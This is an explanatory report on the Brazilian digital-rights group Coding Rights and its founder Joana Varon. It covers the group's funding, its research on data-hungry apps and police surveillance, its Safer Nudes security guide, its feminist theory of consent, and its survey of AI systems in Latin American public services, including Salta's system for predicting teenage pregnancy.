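# Coding Rights under Joana Varon: its mission, projects and research on technology

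## How Joana Varon founded Coding Rights and what it set out to do

Coding Rights is a Brazilian feminist organisation that studies how digital technologies affect the balance of power, especially between men and women and between rich and poor countries. It also campaigns to change the design of those technologies and the laws that govern them. Joana Varon, a lawyer and researcher, founded it in Rio de Janeiro in 2015 and now runs it with a co-director. Its work has since moved from surveillance and online harassment to algorithms in public services and the land, water and electricity that artificial intelligence uses. It has made submissions to the United Nations and testified in Congress, and has also produced animated GIFs, a deck of fortune-telling cards and a book of feminist science fiction.

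### Varon and the founding

Varon is a lawyer who also holds a degree in international relations, according to a profile by IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups. She entered the field through internet governance, the talks in which governments, companies, engineers and campaigners negotiate how the internet should work. She attended her first Internet Governance Forum, the yearly United Nations conference on the subject, in Rio de Janeiro in 2007. Varon Ferraz (2014) worked with the Chilean group Derechos Digitales and the Association for Progressive Communications to summarise the region's debates on human rights online in *Latin America in a Glimpse*, written for the forum. Around the time she founded Coding Rights, she also worked as a consultant on privacy for Consumers International and on internet governance for Global Partners Digital, a British organisation which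 soon became her largest funder.

In 2017 the Mozilla Foundation made Varon a media fellow, and she spent the fellowship on Chupadados, a series of stories about data collection in Latin America. Her official biography, Coding Rights' *Joana Varon*, also lists a fellowship in human rights and technology at Harvard's Carr Center and an affiliation with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. She also helped start a working group on human rights among the engineers who write the internet's technical standards.

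The new organisation's most public early appearance came on 10 November 2015, when Varon spoke as civil society's chosen representative at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum in João Pessoa, Brazil. She began by correcting her affiliation. According to the forum's captioned transcript, *2015 11 10 Opening Session Main Meeting Hall FINISHED* (2015), she introduced herself as founder and director of Coding Rights, "a female organization" that wanted policymakers to understand technology better and so enforce human rights online. Intellectual Property Watch's *10th Internet Governance Forum Opens in Joao Pessoa, Brazil* (2015) still listed her under a research centre of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university.

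Accounts differ on whether Varon had a co-founder. Some name Natasha Felizi, who had a background in literature and digital art and worked on the early projects, but the records from those years point to Varon alone. Coding Rights' *Annual Report 2016* gives only Varon the title of founder and lists Felizi as in charge of project management and storytelling. *Natasha Felizi*, a profile from the Montreal arts centre Ada X, describes her as developing and coordinating projects at Coding Rights. LACNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, named Varon as the founder in 2017. The disagreement may arise because the group has often presented itself as a collective. The Communication Initiative's *Coding Rights* describes Latin American women and coders who "joined forces" to create it.

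### Brazil's internet laws

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents that exposed mass surveillance of internet traffic. Reports based on them soon showed that the agency had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and the state oil company, Petrobras. Rousseff then pressed Congress to vote on an internet bill that had been pending since 2011, and she signed it in April 2014.

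This law, the Marco Civil da Internet or Internet Bill of Rights, gives users a right to free expression and private communications, and requires their providers to treat all traffic alike, a principle known as net neutrality. As a general rule, it made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court weakened this protection by declaring the article behind it partly unconstitutional, as Democracia Socialista's *Felca, Trump e fatiamentos digitais* recounts.

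Brazil still had no general law on personal data in 2015. Congress passed one, the LGPD, in August 2018, and it took effect two years later. The law lets people ask a company or public body what data it holds about them, and demand that it correct or, in many cases, delete that data. Whoever collects the data needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, and must tell the person what the data is for.

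In her speech in João Pessoa, Varon asked the government for the decree that would put the Marco Civil's net neutrality rules into practice. She also asked for quick approval of the data protection bill, which had already been through a public consultation. Rousseff issued the decree in May 2016, and the data protection law came almost three years after the speech. Coding Rights kept lobbying in the meantime, mostly through the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of Brazilian digital rights groups that formed in 2016. In 2019 it worked on the measure that created a data protection authority and spoke at hearings on an amendment to make data protection a constitutional right, which Congress adopted in 2022. Because so many groups lobbied for the same changes, it is impossible to say how much Coding Rights contributed to the result.

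### Two kinds of code

The organisation's name plays on two meanings of "code", legal code and software code. In her message for the 2016 report, Varon argued that neither is neutral, because in both cases a small group, "mostly white men from the so called Global North", decides which rights people will have online. Software can protect a right that is also protected by law. For example, a statute can forbid a company to read private messages, and strong encryption in the messaging program can make reading them impossible. An organisation that watches only legislators will therefore miss many important decisions.

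One example in her speech, Facebook's Free Basics, shows how the two codes interact. The service let people open a small set of websites and apps without paying for mobile data. Its supporters presented it as a way to bring the poor online. Varon replied that some users in developing countries had access to practically one service and took it for the internet, and she told the audience not to "sell donkeys pretending they are horses". The product's technical and commercial design restricted what users could open, and she proposed a legal remedy, a net neutrality rule that regulators could enforce.

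Coding Rights also tried to get engineers to consider human rights in their work. With the British group Article 19, it made *Net of Rights*, a short documentary about how technical standards affect human rights, and it helped draft a method for engineers to check for such effects when they design a protocol. Coding Rights' *Annual Report 2017* records that the first document on human rights in the internet engineers' official series drew on that method. Documents of this type are only advisory, so the achievement was to get human rights onto the engineers' agenda.

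Varon described the group's method to IFEX in three steps. The group first studies a technology and its effects on rights, then translates the findings so that other social movements can use them, and finally considers what kind of code would embody different values. In practice, the group combined research, lobbying, software tools, training and art. Gender and Tech Resources' *Digital security workshop- LAVITS, Brasil* documents one small training, a workshop in May 2015 that gave 20 academics and campaigners five hours of practical digital security. The art was meant to reach people who would never attend such a workshop. One such work, an illustrated guide to sending intimate pictures safely called Safer Nudes, was the group's first real success with the press.

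One of Coding Rights' early projects was Radar Legislativo, a website that tracked bills in Congress. Coding Rights' *Radar Legislativo* explains that the site was created because members of both houses kept introducing rival bills on the Marco Civil and data protection while the government was still consulting the public on those subjects, and campaigners had no automated way to follow them. The site covered bills on access, privacy, free expression and gender. A Telegram bot sent alerts when a bill moved, and by 2019 subscribers also received an agenda for the week and, on Fridays, a list of new bills.

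An independent count supports the claim that there were too many bills to follow by hand. CGI.br's *De olho no legislativo* summarises a 2017 workshop where Bruno Bioni presented monitoring by NIC.br, the body that administers Brazil's internet domain. A search on 16 criteria had found 2,897 bills, of which his team judged 305 relevant. By the time of the workshop, the list had grown to 460, with 83.4% from the lower house. Bioni added that such bills had multiplied after the Marco Civil and that many simply proposed punishments. By then, Coding Rights was no longer the only organisation tracking these bills. It is harder to establish whether its alerts ever affected the outcome of one. The 2016 report credits a campaign by many civil society organisations with major changes to an online defamation bill that opponents named the "spy bill", but it does not specifically credit the tracker.

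The newsletter, *Antivigilância* ("anti-surveillance"), came out in Portuguese and Spanish. In each issue, activists from several Latin American countries wrote about one theme. An issue on "smart cities", for example, had contributors from Chile, Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, and the next one dealt with hate speech and online violence against women and trans people. IFEX dates the newsletter to 2015, but it probably began before the organisation did, because it had reached its fourteenth issue by September 2016, when the group described it as biannual. Its audience was small and specialised, and the project's Twitter account had 1,984 followers in October 2016. The newsletter gave them a Latin American view of a debate that, after Snowden, mostly concerned American agencies and European privacy law.

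### From "women-run" to transfeminist and decolonial

The earliest description of the group's purpose contains little about gender. In 2015, re:publica's *Joana Varon*, a speaker profile for the Berlin conference, described Coding Rights as a "think-and-do tank" that would bring technologists and digital rights advocates closer together. The 2016 report described it as a "women-run organization" with a mission to "expose and redress the power imbalances built into technology", especially between men and women and between North and South. The current version, in Coding Rights' *Annual Report 2025*, refers to a "collective, transfeminist, decolonial, and antiracist perspective of human rights".

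"Transfeminist" describes a feminism that includes trans and non-binary people and treats gender together with race, class and sexuality. On this view, a study of online harassment that counts only "women" as victims will miss people harassed for being trans, as well as the difference that being Black or poor makes. "Decolonial" describes work that looks for power relations inherited from colonialism and tries to undo them. In *Hacking Patriarchy Since 2015*, the report on its 2019 work, Coding Rights applied the idea to the whole life of a device, from mining for its components to dumping the waste, and asked whether innovation was reproducing colonial relationships in a new form.

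The change is partly one of emphasis. The 2016 report already discussed transgender and queer people and complained about white men from the North. In a 2017 interview with LACNIC, Danae Tapia, then of Coding Rights, called for a feminism "with strong race and class components" and for the decolonisation of technology. Coding Rights later made these ideas part of how it defines itself. "Women-run" described who was in charge, whereas with the newer wording the group commits itself to a way of analysing any technology, regardless of who runs the office.

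The larger change is in the remedy. In 2016 the stated hope was for "a better use and implementation of digital technologies", which assumes that the technologies will come and that the task is to make them fairer. The environmental argument weakens that assumption, since making an algorithm fairer doesn't reduce the electricity it uses. Varon had raised the emissions of data centres and the export of electronic waste in the 2017 report, but as background to other concerns. The report for 2025 lists environmental justice first among the areas of work. The main project in that area is TRAMAS, which researches the effects of the technology industry on Latin American communities. Radar Legislativo and the newsletter no longer appear among the projects.

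### Staff and money

Coding Rights has always been small. The IFEX profile, from around 2018, lists six full-time employees, and the core team in 2025 also had six people. Varon and Mariana Tamari, who was the general project manager in 2019, are now co-executive directors. The other four handle communication strategy, finance, community management and social media. The team had a chief technologist in 2016 and a specialist in policy and advocacy in 2019, but neither post is on the 2025 list. The loss of these posts fits the group's turn from software tools towards research, art and coalitions, and means it now relies on its two directors and outside partners for much of its expertise.

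Almost all the money in the years with a published breakdown came from abroad. The two reports give these shares of revenue:

| Funder | Base | Sept 2015 – Oct 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partners Digital | UK | 42% | 7.5% |
| Ford Foundation | US | 20% | 30.9% |
| Open Society Foundations | US | 20% | 29.3% |
| Hivos | Netherlands | – | 13.1% |
| Mozilla | US | – | 10.8% |
| Privacy International | UK | 8.7% | 5.3% |
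| Access Now | US | 4% | – |
| Tactical Tech | Germany | 3.3% | – |
| Web We Want | UK | 1.6% | – |
| Derechos Digitales | Chile | – | 1.4% |
| Association for Progressive Communications | International | – | 1.4% |
| Own returns | Brazil | – | 0.3% |

The Ford Foundation remained a major funder of Coding Rights. It approved $200,000 in June 2019 and added $100,000 in July 2021, for a grant that ran until September 2022. A second grant, listed in the Ford Foundation's *Coding Rights Educational Projects S/S Ltd*, provided another $200,000 up to September 2024. Together, the grants average a little over $90,000 a year.

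The group's awards have come from the same circle of organisations. In 2017 it won the FRIDA award for women in technology, which LACNIC manages. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had funded the group in 2016, also honoured it that year for Chupadados. These prizes are better evidence of its standing among colleagues than of its effect on companies or governments.

This funding is awkward for an organisation that criticises Latin America's dependence on the North. Ford's second grant, whose stated purpose was "exposing colonialism in the digital space", suggests that funders have not blunted the criticism, which is the usual worry. But it also means that a foundation in New York helped to decide which criticism of colonialism a Brazilian group could afford to make. Taking money from technology companies or the Brazilian state instead would tie the group to the institutions it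 investigates.

The more immediate danger is that funding could run out. Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes severe funding cuts that year by governments including the United States and the Netherlands. Private foundations such as Ford do not depend on those budgets, but they now face more applicants for the same grants.

Varon acknowledged in the 2016 report that Coding Rights needed a financial model that would protect its independence. The plan in that report was to find more funders and secure longer grants, and Open Society paid for the consultant who drew up the strategy. By 2017 the largest funder's share had fallen from 42% to 31%. The plan made Coding Rights less dependent on any single foundation, but almost all of the foundations were still in Europe and the United States.

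## Chupadados and the digital security guides, 2016 to 2019

In 2016 Coding Rights created the Chupadados, or Datasucker, a monster that lives in phones and apps and feeds on personal data. It is based on the chupacabra, or "goat sucker", a creature of Latin American legend that drinks the blood of livestock. The monster links the stories in a series of the same name, which the group published in Portuguese, Spanish and English. In the same years Coding Rights wrote practical guides to protecting intimate pictures and online accounts, and helped to start a network of people who teach digital security.

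### The monster

Varon told Mozilla's blog that the Datasucker is cuter than its ancestor because our devices are charming too, even though we may be in an abusive relationship with them. The figure helps people picture data collection, which they cannot see and which is described in abstract terms. It also simplifies the subject by giving the monster a single appetite. Credit agencies, police forces and app developers want data for different reasons, and some services cannot work without it.

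Coding Rights' *What is the Chupadados and where has it been?* groups the stories into four areas. "City" covers cameras and transport cards, and "home" covers connected appliances. "Pocket" is about phones and how companies use them to estimate what the owner can spend. "Body" is about apps and gadgets that record health, sex and menstruation. The home area seems to have stayed empty, since the page has only the word "Soon" for it and the menu on Coding Rights' project site has no such heading.

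Coding Rights' *DATASUCKER* credits partners in Brazil, Chile, Argentina, Mexico and Colombia. Varon and Felizi decided on the themes in conversations with journalists, activists, lawyers and privacy specialists. The Open Society Foundations supported the first phase and Derechos Digitales the second.

### Is using a free service unpaid work?

The stories all argue that users produce, without pay, the data that companies depend on. Every click, like and pause on a website adds to this data, which the company turns into profiles and uses to sell advertising. To show the scale, Coding Rights multiplied one billion Facebook users by 20 minutes a day and correctly arrived at more than 300 million hours of free work a day (about 333 million).

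But the sum measures time spent on Facebook, and whether that time is work is the point in dispute. People spend much of it reading and watching for their own pleasure. The hours also don't measure what the data is worth. Facebook's revenue in 2016 was about $27.6 billion, or $75 million a day. Divided by 333 million hours, that is roughly 23 cents an hour, before any of the company's costs. Few users object, perhaps because the amount is trivial for each of them, though it is enormous for the company.

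Felizi and Varon made a more interesting version of the argument in their story on period trackers. They compared the effort of entering data into such an app to housework and childcare, which women have long done unpaid and which people who track their own lives with gadgets rarely count. The comparison is stronger as a point about who profits than as a point about labour, because a woman who logs her cycle also does so for herself.

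Courts may put a price on such data without deciding whether the people who produce it are workers. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, lost an appeal to stop millions of users from claiming damages for the use of their personal data.

### Period trackers

Coding Rights published *MENSTRUAPPS*, its story on period trackers, on 28 November 2016. Felizi and Varon first searched for terms such as "menstrual cycle" and "fertility", which returned 1,116 results, or 225 without repeats. They picked the apps with the most downloads and those that the press and people around them mentioned most. Then they read the terms of use, privacy policies and marketing, and worked out how each company made money. An infographic showed the information the apps requested, including details about alcohol, sex, sleep, mood and vaginal discharge.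 Varon objected that users handed over all this to learn only when their next period was due and when they were fertile.

The main contrast was between Glow and Clue. Glow, with about 3 million users, came out of an incubator whose stated aim was to explore "data as a commodity". Its policy let it share users' information with other companies, anonymized only in some cases, and keep their content after they left. Clue, a German app with about 5 million downloads, worked without an account, so the data could stay on the phone. For users who opened an account, Clue promised to encrypt personal details and store them separately from the menstrual data.

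Felizi and Varon concluded that all the apps depended on data to survive financially. The evidence for this is good for Glow but weak for Clue. Clue carried no advertisements and was funded by $10 million from investors, so nobody could yet tell how it would make money.

A larger weakness of the method is that a privacy policy reveals only what a company reserves the right to do. A researcher has to intercept an app's traffic to find out what it sends and to whom. Felizi and Varon relied on others, such as Consumer Reports, for technical evidence. Consumer Reports' testers had found that almost anyone with a Glow user's email address could reach her data through a feature for couples. The published text also discusses only four trackers in any detail, so it cannot show how common their practices were among the other 221.

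Later evidence supported the warnings about two of the four apps. California's attorney general reached a $250,000 settlement with Glow in 2020 over privacy and security failures. Felizi and Varon had found no separate privacy policy for Maya, an Indian app. In 2019 Privacy International, one of the Chupadados collaborators, intercepted Maya's traffic and found that it was sending Facebook what users entered about their moods and contraception. The developer then removed Facebook's code from the app.

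The biggest case concerned Flo, an app that Felizi and Varon did not discuss. Flo's developers had built a software development kit from Meta, a ready-made package of code, into the app. When a user answered questions about her last period or whether she wanted to get pregnant, the code recorded her answers for Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women's Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had broken California's privacy law by recording them. The women who sued had used Flo between 2016 and 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *Period-Tracking App Flo Settles Data Sharing Class Action*, so the recording took place while the Chupadados stories were coming out.

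Meta argued that it had received the data only "secondhand", but the judge rejected this and let the verdict stand, according to The Record's *Judge rejects Meta attempt to overturn Flo privacy verdict*. *Tracking Periods and Consumer Data*, an article from the University of North Carolina's law journals, reports that Meta planned to appeal and puts the possible penalty at up to $5,000 per violation. In Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025), the women's lawyer estimates that there are up to 1.6 million claimants. At the full rate, one violation for each of them would total $8 billion.

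Google, Flo and the analytics company Flurry instead settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the women's lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that by October 2026 the judge had said he would give the settlement final approval.

So the general warning was right, and period apps did pass intimate data to advertising companies. But the Flo case also shows the limit of judging apps by their privacy policies. The US Federal Trade Commission, which settled with Flo in 2021, alleged that the company had promised to keep users' health data private, and a researcher who trusted that promise would have rated the app well.

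### Dating apps and targeted ads

The next study, *STD(ata)*, applied the same method to Tinder, Happn, OkCupid and Grindr in June 2017. Dias and Varon found that all four shared user information with partner companies and could keep it after a user deleted her account. They framed this as a question of consent, an idea that Varon later developed into a theory. They argued that treating a click on "accept" as consent to an unreadable policy is like treating a lack of resistance as consent to sex.

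Here too the technical findings came from other researchers. Researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF had caught Happn sending user data to a marketing company, which its own terms prohibited. Happn replied that the data was "completely anonymous when processed". Nguyen Hoang, in Kyoto, had shown how to locate any Grindr user by trilateration. Grindr displayed the distance to each profile, so an observer could note the distance from three places, draw a circle with that radius around each, and find the user where the circles crossed. Grindr responded by letting users hide their distance, and hid it by default in countries with a history of anti-gay violence, such as Russia.

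Later evidence has supported these warnings more than the method might suggest. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council published traffic tests of ten popular apps, including all four of these dating apps, and counted at least 135 advertising and profiling companies that received data. The sample also included Clue, so even the most careful of the period trackers was sending some data to outside companies. Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing data without valid consent, and an Oslo court upheld the fine in 2024. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium reported in 2024 that six of 15 dating apps, including Grindr and Happn, had still been open to a form of trilateration, which can reveal a user's location.

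A third story, in July 2018, covered targeted advertising. VentureBeat's *Fuzzify.me shows how advertisers are targeting you on Facebook* reports that Varon examined Facebook ads collected from about 7,000 volunteers and found that most ads for baby products went to women. Coding Rights' *Fuzzify.me* describes a browser extension she made with two other Mozilla fellows to show users how advertisers were targeting them and let them clear their advertising categories in one click. Civic Tech Field Guide (2022) lists the tool as inactive, with no updates since 2018.

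### Surveillance at the Rio Olympics

The main city story, Kayyali's *I went hunting surveillance equipment during the Olympic Games*, deals with state surveillance. Kayyali describes walking around the venues in Rio in August 2016 with a specially adapted phone. The Brazilian authorities had bought drones, facial recognition equipment, 2,000 new cameras and four balloons with 13 cameras each. Kayyali expected to see this technology everywhere and did see some of it, including a balloon above the homes of a favela, but the soldiers and police with automatic rifles stood out most.

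Kayyali concluded that the police and army still preferred older methods, which social media had made easier. In April 2015 police set up a Facebook page in the name of Maré Vive, a community group in a Rio favela, and posted pictures of drug traffickers on it. The traffickers suspected residents and threatened them with torture and death. In São Paulo an army captain, Willian Pina Botelho, used fake profiles on social networks and Tinder to infiltrate a group of protesters. Police arrested 21 of them before a demonstration in September 2016.

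Kayyali's impression needed other evidence, because a person can't detect a wiretap by walking through a city. In 2017, Coding Rights' *A costly, inefficient and non-transparent system* provided some. This longer study drew on court files, press investigations and freedom of information requests. The balloons had cost 5 million reais each and by then lay idle, partly because filling one with helium cost another 40,000 reais. One had caught fire in the air during the Games.

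The contrast between gadgets and infiltration is less clear in the same study's account of a case against 23 activists in Rio, where police used both. They had tapped more than 40 phone lines and obtained a court order for the contents of at least 30 Facebook profiles. A police sergeant first streamed video of demonstrations to one of the expensive new command centres, which acted partly on what he sent. After protesters had questioned him several times, he posed as a student, gained their trust and joined a closed Telegram group.

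The authorities denied any wrongdoing. The army and the military prosecutors each closed an inquiry into Botelho, saying he had carried out "intelligence observation" rather than infiltration. Coding Rights was less convincing on whether cameras prevent crime. It pointed out that thefts in Rio reached a record in April 2017 despite thousands of cameras, but without a comparison nobody can tell how many thefts there would have been had there been no cameras.

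### Safer Nudes

The best-known guide, Coding Rights' *Safer nudes!* (2016), is a short illustrated zine to print and fold. It is dated 2016, but activists launched it at a women's party during the Internet Governance Forum in João Pessoa in November 2015. Varon told Refinery29 (2017) that other guides usually opened with "do not share nudes", which she found patronising and useless to people already sharing them. Felizi added that such advice amounts to telling women and queer people to hide who they are.

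The alternative is harm reduction, an approach that accepts a risky practice and tries to make it less dangerous. Felizi, Varon and Sosa, in *Safer Nudes*, give four main steps:

- **Hide identifying marks.** Keep the face, tattoos, birthmarks, scars and furniture out of the picture, or blur them.
- **Strip the metadata.** A phone attaches hidden information to each photo, such as the time, the place and the model of the device. An editing app can remove it.
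- **Encrypt.** With end-to-end encryption only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it.
- **Delete, or hide well.** Erase the picture after sending it or keep it in an encrypted folder, and check for automatic backups.

The first two steps are the most durable because they still help after a picture has leaked. Encryption keeps outsiders from seeing the picture, but it doesn't stop the recipient from sharing it, which is how most "revenge porn" begins. Apps that block screenshots help a little, but the recipient can still photograph the screen with another phone.

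The advice on chat apps was inconsistent from the start. Felizi and colleagues told readers never to use WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage or any app that showed their phone number or let the recipient download the image. In 2017 the group recommended Confide and Wickr, which did neither. In the same zine they also called for open-source software, which outsiders can inspect, but Confide's code was closed. A few months later Dias and Varon recommended Signal, Wire and Telegram's "secret" chats, although Signal then required a phone number that contacts could see. The two lists address different dangers. Confide and Wickr were meant to limit what the recipient could learn or keep, while Signal is strongest against eavesdroppers.

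Changes to the apps have since resolved part of the conflict. Amazon, which had bought Wickr, closed the app's free version at the end of 2023. Signal has let users hide their phone number behind a username since 2024 and can send pictures that open only once. Trainers now commonly recommend Signal, and Cyber-Women, a digital security curriculum for women, lists it as a safer channel for nudes. Coding Rights warns that the zine's advice on chat apps needs updating but stands by the other tips.

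### GIFs, trainers and the question of effect

Safersisters followed in 2018 and broke the advice into even smaller pieces. Each animated GIF gave one tip, for instance on choosing a chat app or not reusing passwords. Coding Rights' *Safersisters* explains that feminist groups had already written excellent security manuals, but that many women never saw them. GIFs could reach these women on the social networks they already used. But a tip this short has no room for the reasons behind it, so readers cannot easily tell when it is out of date.

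By 2018, Coding Rights had also co-founded a network of transfeminist digital security trainers in response to growing threats against women, LGBTQI people, artists, journalists and activists in Brazil. In 2019 it ran emergency sessions. The network moved its training online during the pandemic, and a member told Oak Foundation (2022) that this had brought in many more women from rural and remote areas. The network, now called the Transfeminist Network of Digital Care, turned the course into a game and arranged to teach the method to trainers abroad.

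The guides also spread. In *Safer Nudes Nigeria*, Aumarh and Xeenarh rewrote the zine for a country that punishes gay sex with prison, so a leaked picture can expose someone to blackmail or arrest. They worked with Nigerian LGBT groups and had funding from Counterpart International, an American development organisation. *Safer sexting*, a training exercise from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), teaches much the same steps, but also tells partners to agree in advance what will happen to the pictures if they break up, which the zine does not. Computer scientists now study harm reduction too. In *SoK*, Samper and Ferreira (2025) reviewed 10,026 search results to find technology that makes sexting safer without forbidding it.

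This evidence doesn't show whether readers changed their habits. Coding Rights has published no before-and-after survey, and most of the testimony comes from people close to the work. In Mozilla Foundation's *Meet Amarela*, a Brazilian trainer names Chupadados as an inspiration, but the project's credits also list an "Amarela", who may be the same person.

Ethnographic research among Brazilian women who exchanged nudes in those years is the closest thing to a field test of Safer Nudes. It treats the zine as an attempt to change sexual morality as much as a security manual, and it supports the zine's premise, since women who knew the risks kept sending pictures. It also shows how precautions failed in a private Facebook group that vetted every member and banned screenshots. After about a year, someone copied the group's conversations and sent them to a member's family. The other members suspected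 her boyfriend, who may have just found her account open.

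## From consent to artificial intelligence in public services, 2019 to 2023

Varon's work on artificial intelligence grew out of the dating-app study, which had raised the question of when clicking "accept" counts as consent. From 2019 she pursued this question with Paz Peña, a Chilean researcher. They first listed the qualities that consent needs, then turned to governments that ask for personal data in return for benefits. This led them to the software that some of those governments were using to score poor families and their children.

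### What consent needs

In *The ability to say NO on the Internet*, Peña and Varon found it strange that two of the main public debates of the time, over #MeToo and Cambridge Analytica, were both about consent but hardly overlapped. Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook data on millions of people. In *Consent to our Data Bodies*, Peña and Varon (2019) turned to feminist writing on sexual consent to connect the two debates.

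Feminist critics argue that some people have much less power to refuse than others, although the law usually treats consent as the act of a free and rational individual. An actress may be unable to turn down a producer if refusing would end her career, and the writer Sara Ahmed describes people in such a position as "deprived of no". Peña and Varon see the same problem online. Someone whose cheap phone plan covers only WhatsApp can reject WhatsApp's terms, but she then loses the one messaging app she can afford.

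Their matrix compares the qualities that feminists ask of sexual consent with those in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many countries have taken as a model for their own data protection laws.

| Consent over the body | Consent over data |
|---|---|
| Active | An unambiguous, affirmative act |
| Clear | Intelligible, in plain language |
| Informed | Informed |
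| Specific | Specific, and distinct from other matters |
| Freely given | Freely given |
| Retractable | Easy to withdraw |
| Ongoing | – |
| Mutual | – |
| Based on equal power | – |
| Mindful of history and social structures | – |
| Adapted to the situation | Universal norms |

The first six rows nearly match, but Peña and Varon object that a website combines all six in one click, whereas between two people they are separate acts. The remaining rows are harder because rewording a privacy policy cannot make a user as powerful as the company that wrote it. Peña and Varon therefore have little faith in reformers who want shorter policies and opt-in boxes. They are closer to scholars such as Helen Nissenbaum, who thinks companies cannot obtain true consent because they don't know where the data will end up.

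The matrix is a little unfair to the GDPR, whose preamble rules out consent as a legal ground where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the other party is a public authority. The demand for equal power is also so strict that almost no agreement with a large company could meet it. Berkman Klein Center's *The Ability to Say NO On the Internet* (2019) presents the study as "a critical provocation" more than a recipe, and the study works better as a provocation.

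### Benefits in return for data

In 2019 Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, warned of the "digital welfare state", which uses data and algorithms to run social benefits and services. Varon and Peña (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and consent*, applied the theory to such states. Consent is valid only if a person can refuse. Someone who needs a benefit that only the state provides cannot realistically refuse, so her signature on the form is not consent.

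They cite Colombia, where people had to let the state share their data with other databases or risk losing benefits under SISBÉN, the system that ranks households by need. They also cite Chile, where families had to sign a letter of acceptance to join a programme for children at risk. In the government's model letter for declining, families would state that they did so "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service".

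The strongest reply is that public bodies often don't need consent. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. Brazil's data protection law lets public bodies use the data they need to carry out policies set out in law, and Argentina's doesn't require consent for data that the state collects to perform its functions. Tax offices work this way, and few people think they should ask permission first.

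Varon and Peña concede that there are grounds other than consent, including the public interest, but ask whose interest a system serves if it automates old inequalities. This is a better argument against a government than the one about consent, because a state that relies on the public interest has to show that its system does some good and needs the data it takes. The consent argument still supports the narrower point that a government can't cite the signatures it collects as proof that poor families agreed.

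The article proposes collective consent as a remedy, modelled on the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, under which states must consult a people before taking decisions that affect it. But most benefit claimants, unlike Indigenous peoples, lack institutions that can represent them, and the article leaves open who would give or refuse consent on their behalf.

### Not My A.I.

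Not My A.I. is a website and research project in which Varon and Peña looked for artificial intelligence systems in public services across Latin America. They searched public sources and sent a questionnaire to digital rights networks in the region. By April 2021 they had found 24 projects in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay that they thought were likely to harm gender equality. The projects were in education, the courts, policing, public health and social benefits. The Feminist Internet Research Network (FIRN), a programme of APC, published the full report, *Not My AI*.

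The list includes only systems likely to cause harm, so there is no total to compare the 24 with, and the count cannot show how common harmful systems are. Digital rights groups also hear more about controversial projects than about dull ones, and governments often announced a system in the press and then released no further information. Several of the 24 were pilots, so their harm was still a prediction. FIRN claims only that the list points to trends and proves that governments in the region were already using AI, and 24 examples are enough to support those claims.

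From these cases and earlier criticism, much of it about the United States, Varon and Peña drew seven categories of what they call Oppressive A.I.:

- Surveillance of the poor. The state turns poverty into machine-readable data and watches people who depend on public services more closely than those who can pay for private ones.
- Embedded racism. The system reproduces racial exclusion while appearing more objective than the officials it replaces.
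- Patriarchal by design. It sorts people into two genders, or builds in stereotypes about women and sexuality.
- Colonial extractivism of data bodies and territories. Companies treat personal data as a free raw material, and the machines also consume energy and minerals from places such as the lithium fields of Argentina, Bolivia and Chile.
- Automation of neoliberal policies. Software narrows benefits to a selected few and treats poverty as a fault of individuals.
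- Precarious labour. Badly paid workers label the images and clean the databases.
- Lack of transparency. Outsiders cannot examine the system, including the people and institutions around it.

The categories are meant to prompt questions before anyone builds a system. Most ethical codes for AI cover how to make it fair or safe, whereas Varon and Peña first ask why a government needs it and who profits. Their questions are a useful corrective because an accurate, unbiased program can still serve a bad policy. But refusing to build a system also has a drawback, since an office with too few social workers must still choose which families to visit, and its staff may choose on worse grounds than a program's score.

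The categories are also too broad to rank systems. Nearly all modern AI uses mined metals and tedious human labour, so it falls under at least two of the categories. FIRN concludes that the Argentine system "ticks all the boxes", although the case study has no evidence about the people who prepared the system's data.

### Predicting pregnancy in Salta

That system was the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social (Technological Platform for Social Intervention) in Salta, a poor province in northern Argentina. The province's Ministry of Early Childhood developed it with Microsoft to predict which pupils would leave school and which girls would become pregnant. *What Artificial Intelligence is hiding* (Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider, 2023) cites official figures of 4,914 births to girls under 19 in 2017, more than 18% of all births in the province.

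The system became notorious on 11 April 2018, when Salta's governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, praised it on television. He claimed it could foresee five or six years ahead, by name and address, which girls were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) recounts that Congress opened hearings on legalising abortion the same week. Urtubey opposed legalisation, and the programme showed him on a split screen with live pictures of the protests.

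The data came mainly from a survey of poor neighbourhoods in the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017. It covered almost 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The records included each girl's age, ethnicity, country of origin, disabilities, neighbourhood and household size, whether the bathroom had hot water, whether the head of the household had dropped out of school, and whether she was or had been pregnant. They had no information on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence, and the ministry collected no such data on boys. For minors, interviewers got consent from the "head of family", so the girls had no chance to refuse.

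According to Eticas Foundation, which cites a 2018 study by the World Wide Web Foundation, the model was a boosted decision tree that used up to 80 variables. A decision tree sorts people by a series of simple questions, such as whether the home has hot water. Boosting combines the results of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, into a score. The ministry received a list of girls with an estimated likelihood of pregnancy for each.

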